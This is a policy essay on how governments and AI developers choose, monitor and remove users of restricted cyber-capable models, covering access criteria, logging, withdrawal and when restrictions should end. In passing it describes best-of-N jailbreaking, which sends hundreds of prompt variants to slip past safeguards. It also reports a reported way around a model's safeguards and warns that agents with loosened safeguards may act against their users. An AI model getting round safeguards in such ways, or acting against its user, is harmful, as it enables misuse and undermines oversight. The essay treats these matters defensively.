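The messages are the best public evidence that the government passes judgement on individual users. The earliest is five weeks older than the framework.

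The framework does not appear to have been made public by early December. On 3 December officials met six companies to discuss the administration's AI accord, a separate agreement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December and to aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the announced steps concerns how users are chosen.

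### Gold Eagle and the White House's denial

The June order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it jointly. It is meant to stop organisations from wasting effort on the same flaws, confirm which flaws are real and decide which to repair first (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). This is useful because Glasswing's members have found flaws much faster than anyone has repaired them. The White House did not name the participating companies.

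Later that week, CNBC cited a source who said Gold Eagle would also let the White House decide which organisations may test or use the newest models, according to a Romanian summary, Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*. Anthropic and OpenAI might then need government approval for the partners in Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases, that testing is voluntary and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models.

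There is no public evidence that Gold Eagle has taken on this role. The government says it took the names of trusted partners from customer lists it received through the Office of the National Cyber Director, which suggests that the selection runs through that office instead. Gold Eagle would also be an unstable place to put such decisions because it relies on legal protections for companies that share threat information. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September, and in August the Senate voted to extend them only to 11 December.

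The official's denial is harder to accept. It may be literally true, because clearing early users is not the same as approving a public release. But if a developer releases a model only to partners the government has cleared, then by choosing those partners the government determines how widely the model is released. Anthropic also needed the government's approval to restore Mythos 5 in June, and it now reviews applications for its top access tier jointly with the government.

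### The arrangement judged as a set of access criteria

The 14 items that a developer's rules should contain are a fair standard for a government too:

| Items | What the government has made public |
|---|---|
| 1. Capability and evidence | The capability is hacking; the test is classified |
| 2–3. Applicants, purposes and proof | A general aim of protecting critical infrastructure; no eligibility rules |
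| 4–6. Security, permitted use and records | Protections for the developer's model during government review; nothing for partners |
| 7. Price | No terms |
| 8. Who decides | The NSA director decides which models are covered; developers and unnamed officials choose partners |
| 9. Deadline | 30 days for the government's own access; none for applicants |
| 10–11. Reasons and appeal | None |
| 12. Withdrawal and expiry | None |
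| 13. Statistics | None, apart from the number of messages in the court index |
| 14. End condition | None for the partner stage |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules are better than this on nearly every item an applicant needs. It is not even clear whether anyone can apply. If officials work from developers' customer lists, a water company that has never bought an AI model may have no way to apply.

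### The case for government selection and secrecy

The best argument for involving the government is that it has information developers lack. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service secretly controls an applicant, or that intruders are already inside the applicant's network, neither of which an identity document would show. Officials may also know which small supplier a power grid depends on, and could give that supplier priority even if it would never be a large customer.

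A government office has no sales interest in who gets access, but if it chooses users from a developer's customers, its list will still reflect whom the developer chose to sell to. To correct for that, the office would have to accept nominations from elsewhere, such as hospital associations.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold. With a full list of trusted partners, attackers would know which organisations' logins to steal. The government also argues that the names come from confidential customer lists and that disclosure could gravely damage national security.

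These reasons justify withholding the test and probably many of the names, although Anthropic itself named eleven of Glasswing's partners. They don't explain why applicants can't be told what kind of organisation qualifies, how long a decision takes or where to complain. The claim about national security is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because the exemption the government cites applies to classified information. The government may have classified the framework later, but it has not explained this publicly.

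Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), objected to regulating such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". That combination is bad for a refused applicant, because the developer can say it followed the government's wishes and the government can say the developer made the decision.

### Favouritism, small developers and allies

Officials who choose users without published criteria can reward friends and punish critics, and outsiders are unlikely to notice. Anthropic had reason to worry about this because the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk in March, after it sought limits on the military use of its models, according to Fortune. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration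 has retaliated against AI companies before and that the public should not trust it blindly.

The events of June are only weak evidence of retaliation. Anthropic lost two models overnight, while OpenAI could negotiate a limited launch. But Fable 5 was already public and Amazon had reported a way around its safeguards, whereas OpenAI had not yet released Sol. The government also lifted Anthropic's restriction within three weeks. Comparing the organisations that each company proposed and the government refused would provide better evidence, but only someone with access to the 28 messages and the original lists could do this.

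Stan (2026) observes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the framework are the big ones. Sources told Axios that the framework would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Those companies avoid a review for now, but a small company about to train a stronger model can't tell whether it will need to plan for one. A 30-day launch delay could hurt a company with little money much more than it would hurt Google.

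Companies that build on other developers' models also need to plan. Arthur Rothrock, who runs the legal software company Legion, supported Protect Democracy's request in court. Legion had filed its own lawsuit against the government 11 days after the June directive.

It is also unclear whether any foreign government, even an ally, can be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The European Union declined to comment and the UK did not respond. Read literally, the June directive barred the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. A British or German team with access might have fixed flaws in widely used software, protecting American users as well.

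### Who should decide

Besides the developer and the government, an independent certifier could vet applicants, as the earlier proposal for competing firms suggests. No such body exists yet for restricted AI models, so its column describes what it could do:

| | Developer | Government office | Independent certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the model and how users behave; knows little about hidden foreign links | Has classified knowledge of threats; may know less about the model | Can inspect an applicant's security; needs others to supply secret information |
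| Conflicts of interest | Gains from large customers and may compete with applicants | Has no sales, but may favour allies | Depends on who pays and appoints it |
| Speed | Anthropic aims for two days to two weeks in its lower tiers | Two weeks for the first organisations in June; no published deadline | Slow at first; faster if one certificate covers several models |
| Accountability | Customers can leave; no independent appeal | Courts and Congress can intervene, but secrecy makes this difficult | Can offer appeals and publish figures if its rules require them |

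The government's conflicts of interest are not only political. The NSA, whose director decides which models are covered, defends American systems but also breaks into foreign ones. It may therefore sometimes want a flaw to stay unrepaired when a defender with access to the model would repair it.

The government is more accountable than a private developer in one respect, because it is subject to public records laws. Protect Democracy used one such law to make the government describe what it was withholding, and so learned how many messages the government had sent about trusted partners. Nobody can use that law to make Anthropic or OpenAI reveal how many applicants they refused.

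The certifier, the developer and the government should share the decision. The certifier is best placed to check applicants' identity, skill and security, and the developer is best placed to define the dangerous capability and watch for misuse. The government should be able to object to a particular applicant when it has information that the others lack. It should have to object within a short deadline, perhaps five working days, and give its full reasons to a reviewer with a security clearance who can overrule it.

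The government's objections need a review because many of them could be mistaken. In the earlier illustrative example, 9,405 legitimate applicants and 10 malicious ones passed the check. Suppose the government uses classified records to keep out four of the 10, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate applicants, or about nine people. Roughly two-thirds of its objections would then be mistakes. That may be acceptable for a very dangerous tool, provided that the nine can get the mistakes corrected. If the government instead had to clear every user in advance and could handle only 100, more than 9,000 legitimate applicants would have to wait.

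Only Congress could give applicants rights that the next administration could not withdraw on its own. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if the statutory process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law should protect users who are refused access as well as developers.

The auditors that companies must hire by 31 December could not easily become the body that vets applicants, because each company hires its own auditors and their job is to monitor models. The vetting body would need money that no single developer can withhold, such as a compulsory fee on every company that restricts a model.

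## Supervising admitted users and ending the restriction

Approval shows only that an applicant met the conditions on the day of the decision. Someone may later steal the login, a colleague may borrow it, or the approved user may attack a system without its owner's permission. An AI agent can also take harmful actions that its user did not intend. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry a risk of misalignment (acting against the user's wishes) as well as misuse, and advises customers to run them in isolated environments.

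Stolen accounts could matter more than dishonest applicants. In the earlier illustrative example, the check admitted 9,405 legitimate users and 10 malicious ones. If thieves took over 0.2% of the legitimate accounts, about 19 more attackers would have access, nearly twice as many as the check had missed.

### The reported breach of Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had accessed Claude Mythos Preview. Its source was a person familiar with the matter. The next day Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it had detected no breach beyond that environment.

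Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic and that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation, so these details still depend on Bloomberg's account.

If the account is accurate, stricter admission rules would not have prevented the breach, because nobody in the group had to apply. The developer's own contractors need the same controls as its customers. A filter for attacks would have had little to detect, since the group reportedly didn't attempt any. Checking each login against a list of expected people and places would have been more likely to catch them.

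### Securing the account

Strong logins are the least intrusive protection because they stop many thieves without anyone reading the user's work. OpenAI also leaves Daybreak's looser safeguards off by default. OpenAI says that after approval, an administrator chooses who may use them, and in its programming tool Codex, the user then turns them on for a request. A colleague who borrows an approved computer for ordinary programming may therefore never use them.

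Account security has a fairly small effect on privacy. The developer or its verification company handles identity documents, and employers may have to carry out background checks on their staff. A user can still lend a physical key to someone else, and to detect this sharing the developer has to record where and when people log in, which can reveal a good deal about their lives.

Strict security rules can lock out honest users too. Individual Daybreak users must turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, but it is unavailable for accounts that an employer manages. In one unverified report, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a forum user with access since April describes running into this problem with a work account. Support suggested a personal account, which passed the identity check but then came back as possibly ineligible. OpenAI moved its deadline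 for hardware keys from 1 September to 1 October. A developer could use such a delay to find users who cannot comply and offer them another way to qualify.

### Logs and the people who read them

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites this method, along with longer campaigns such as espionage and extortion, as a reason for keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, also from Anthropic, reports misuse through stolen business logins, which it says are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

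Both companies have designed alternatives for customers who cannot let a developer hold their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems compare related requests but OpenAI's staff cannot read them. The three arrangements differ mainly in who stores the data and who looks into a warning:

| | Anthropic's default | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
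|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses | The customer, or OpenAI under keys the customer controls |
| Who investigates a warning | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff; OpenAI sees only the type and severity |
| Privacy cost | Reviewers can read flagged work | Software scans the work | Software scans the work; a user may need to share it to appeal |
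| Weakness | Some regulated firms cannot accept it | A dishonest customer could ignore a warning | OpenAI may have to act without seeing the evidence |

Anthropic's alternative suits a large bank, whose security department can investigate an employee. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers, and many in regulated industries wanted their own staff to do the reviewing because of rules on who may see certain information. It is much less suitable for a two-person testing firm, where the person who receives the warning may have caused it. Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether the company also receives a signal in that case. OpenAI's design is safer for such a firm because OpenAI learns of the problem and can act. A developer could also have an outside reviewer examine warnings about very small firms.

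Anthropic's alternative was not yet generally available by early December. OpenAI says it already requires its own alternative for GPT-6 Cyber projects that use zero data retention. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's alternative does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. An independent researcher on such a plan therefore gets less privacy than a company.

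If records are kept for only 30 days, an attacker who spreads a break-in over two months could stay partly hidden, but keeping them longer would give a thief more to steal. Customers also need to know the maximum retention period. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes 30 days as a minimum, which a safety investigation or a legal duty can extend.

### Notice, suspension and withdrawal

A warning from an automated system is a reason to investigate a user, but it is usually too weak to justify removing them. In the illustrative example, 10 of the 29 attackers passed the check and 19 stole accounts. If monitoring flags 80% of the attackers and 1% of the 9,386 honest users, it flags about 23 attackers and 94 honest users. A developer that withdrew access after every flag would remove about four honest users for each attacker.

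The first response should therefore be the smallest one that stops the possible harm:

| What the developer sees | First response | When to tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| One suspicious request | Block that request | Immediately, in the error message |
| A login active in two countries within an hour | Suspend that login | Immediately, through a separate security contact |
| An attack on a system outside the approval | Pause the attack tools and ask for the owner's permission | When the pause begins |
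| No working security key | Return to ordinary safeguards until the user registers one | Immediately |
| An expired certificate or missed payment | Keep access on for a few weeks | In advance |
| Confirmed misuse | Withdraw approval | Immediately, unless this would help an attacker |

The separate contact matters because a thief may be reading the account owner's email. But using it can compromise an employee's privacy, since the employer might learn about the employee's activity before anyone has established what happened. The message should describe the problem without including the employee's prompts.

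Suspension can force innocent users to give up more privacy than monitoring did. A penetration tester may have to prove a client's permission by sending the developer the client's contract, or a record of flaws the client hasn't repaired. The developer should accept redacted documents and let an outside reviewer see the redacted parts. After withdrawing a user's access, the developer has good reason to keep a record to stop the same person from reapplying under another name. It should limit the record to the evidence and the reason for the withdrawal, and set a date for deleting it.

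### OpenAI's mistaken removal of Daybreak users

In August, OpenAI removed some individual Daybreak Blue users because of a fault in its own identity checks. According to its help page, it let them apply again under the current requirements. Those requirements have since become stricter, and a user who qualified earlier in the year without a hardware key now needs one. In August, OpenAI also told ordinary applicants on the same page that verification allowed no retries or appeals. By late November, a refused applicant could try again if the process offered another attempt, but support staff still could not change a result.

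OpenAI has not explained whether the fault admitted people who did not qualify or misclassified people who did. It has not published how many accounts it removed. Removing access quickly would be reasonable if many of the users had never passed a proper check. If most had passed one, OpenAI could have let them keep access for a few days while it repeated the check. In either case, it should have had a person examine the applications that failed the second time, because a faulty system had already made a mistake about these users.

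Removing a user over payment is much less urgent. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user reports losing approval on 7 July only because the account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. The notice included instructions to contact support about errors, but support replied it could not override the result. A lapsed subscription does not make a verified tester more dangerous, so the developer should restore approval when the user pays again, unless something else has changed.

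### Three earlier restrictions and how they ended

For most of the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Without a licence, they could generally sell only weak products abroad, often with 40-bit keys, while American customers could buy products with 128-bit keys. By the middle of the decade, a group of ordinary computers could try all of the trillion or so possible 40-bit keys within days. The restriction was meant to let the government keep reading foreign messages, but it also left honest foreign customers exposed to criminals.

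On 14 January 2000 the US Commerce Department began allowing companies to export encryption products with keys of any length to private users in almost every country, after one technical review of each product. The government wanted to support online commerce and privacy, and to let American companies compete. The export control had lasted until well after determined foreign users could get strong encryption elsewhere, either from foreign companies or as a free download.

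Some of the damage lasted much longer than the rule. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick some browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, because many servers still supported them. An AI developer that lifts a restriction should also retire the weakened versions and old filters built for it. Otherwise, defenders may keep using them without realising that something better is available.

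The US military also made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres, so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. Civilians got around this with ground stations at precisely known positions, which measured the error in the signal and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard ran a network of these stations, so one part of the government was paying to correct an error that another part had introduced.

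A 1996 presidential policy set a goal of ending the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals within ten years and required an annual review from 2000. President Clinton announced the end of the practice on 1 May 2000, and the military switched it off that night. The military no longer needed it because it had shown that it could deny GPS signals in a particular region when necessary. The review date probably helped, because it required the president to decide whether the original reason still applied. The AI equivalent of regional denial would be a filter that blocks attacks precisely enough for the developer to open the rest of the model.

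Satellite imagery has the most useful rules for AI developers to copy. Private American satellite operators need a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Companies objected that a draft of new rules in 2019 would hold them back while foreign competitors sold similar images. Under the final rules, which took effect in July 2020, the conditions depend on who else can supply comparable images:

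| Tier | Who else offers comparable images | Conditions | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources outside the American licensing system | Fewest | An equally capable model that anyone can download or use |
| 2 | Only other American licence holders | The government can order temporary limits, for example in a conflict | Other developers' restricted models |
| 3 | Nobody | Extra temporary conditions, generally for one year and up to three in total | No comparable model |

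In August 2023, three years after the rules took effect, NOAA removed 39 of the temporary conditions from operators' licences. The time limit meant that officials could not just leave them in place. Three years would be far too long for AI, where open models have recently trailed the leading ones by 4 to 7 months. The distinction between the first two tiers carries over well, though, because a capability is not freely available to attackers when two developers offer it and both vet their users.

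The three cases show that an old restriction can continue to hurt honest users after its main benefit has shrunk, even when nobody profits from higher prices. They don't show that restrictions should always end early. Governments chose to loosen these controls, and many others remain in force.

### Four end conditions for AI access

A developer can apply these lessons by publishing a test for each event that could end or loosen its restriction. The thresholds here are illustrative:

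| Event | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent tools are freely available | An unrestricted model reaches 90% of the restricted model's score on named exploit-writing tasks | Lift the restriction on that capability |
| Safeguards are strong and precise enough | Outside testers get no working exploit in 1,000 hours, and the filters block under 5% of a fixed set of defensive tasks | Open the model with those safeguards |
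| Critical software has been repaired | 90% of the severe flaws found in named programs by a set date have patches that most users have installed | Loosen the restriction |
| The review date arrives | Six months have passed | Lift the restriction or publish new evidence for it |

Independent testers should judge the first two, because the developer may earn more from a longer restriction. They should use the same tasks, time and computing budget for each model. A single overall score could mislead, because a model can earn partial credit for exploits it never completes, as Kimi K3 did.

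Safeguards need to pass the test for both strength and precision, because a filter that blocks every security question would be strong but useless to defenders. In June, Anthropic called making safeguards both strong and precise enough "a major challenge" and said that, to its knowledge, no developer had done it. A passing result would also need to expire, because attackers will invent methods that the testers did not try.

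The condition about repairs should cover a predetermined list of flaws. The flaws that Project Glasswing had found but not yet repaired would take nearly seven years to fix at the average rate from April to October, about 1,550 patches a month. This is only a rough upper estimate because one patch can repair several flaws and repairs may speed up. But a developer that waited for every flaw to be repaired would probably never lift its restriction, since better models will keep finding more. Repairing the listed flaws also doesn't protect people from other flaws, so meeting this condition should loosen the restriction rather than end it.

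The review date covers everything the other conditions miss, including a mistake about the original danger. At the review, the developer should have to justify continuing the restriction. If it only had to say it had considered the matter, the review could easily become a formality.

### Anthropic's forecast against events since June

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. That period runs from early December 2026 to early June 2027, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

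OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was reportedly already about as capable as Mythos Preview, but OpenAI gave it only to vetted users. Under the satellite rules, this case would fall in the second tier, which is not enough reason to open the capability to everyone.

Open models were further behind. In July, Kimi K3's failure to complete any exploits in government tests was good evidence for continuing the restriction on exploit writing. By December that evidence was five months old, which is within the range of open models' lag, so a newer open model could have been able to complete them. Anthropic or a government tester should repeat the comparison now.

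The safeguards condition has had a mixed result. A week after Anthropic wrote that nobody had strong enough safeguards for general access to Mythos-level hacking ability, it released Fable 5 to everyone with filters that blocked most security work. This improved access by lifting the restriction on the model's other abilities, but it didn't meet the condition for hacking ability, because the filters blocked too much of defenders' work. The repair condition had not been met by October either.

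On the published evidence, restricting exploit writing still looks justified in early December, but a review is due. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced security tools. It cannot easily vet that many one by one, and its reviews for Red Team Access already take longer than the two-week target.

Anthropic has instead restricted access to each new Mythos model. It designated Mythos 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 on 31 August and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November as models that need extra safeguards. In late November its list still showed all three as available only to approved partners, with no condition for opening any of them. If the restriction period restarts with every release, restrictions could continue indefinitely. The condition for ending a restriction should apply to a level of ability, so that Anthropic could open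 access to Mythos 5's abilities when attackers have an equivalent and still restrict those that only Mythos 5.2 has.

### Figures that would let outsiders judge a programme

A developer could publish a short set of figures every quarter, without naming any user:

| Figure | How to count it | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate by size of applicant | Compare applicants with similar security and proof of skill | Small organisations fail more often under the same conditions |
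| Median waiting time | Include applications that are still open | Waits approach the time open models need to catch up |
| Appeals upheld | Give the number of refusals, appeals and reversals | Reviewers reverse almost nothing, or very many decisions |
| Withdrawals | Separate misuse, theft, security lapses, payment and developer error | Many honest users lose access through errors |
| Unauthorised access | Count incidents and the days until the developer stopped each one | Intruders remain for weeks |
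| Human review | Count the accounts whose content staff opened, and how many had misused the model | Staff read a lot of innocent work |

The waiting time a developer reports can depend heavily on which applications it counts. Suppose a developer receives 100 applications, decides 40 of them in a median of five days and leaves the other 60 waiting for more than two months. It could truthfully report a median decision time of five days, but the median wait across all 100 applications would be more than two months.

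The number of successful appeals is also hard to interpret alone. If no appeals succeed, the first decisions could have been excellent, or the second reviewer could have just repeated them. Rechecking a sample of refusals, including some that nobody appealed, would help tell the difference.

A developer should separately report withdrawals caused by its own errors. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user says support described the August fault as affecting "a limited number of users", which could mean ten people or a thousand. OpenAI could publish how many users lost access, how many applied again, how many regained it, and how long they had to work without it.
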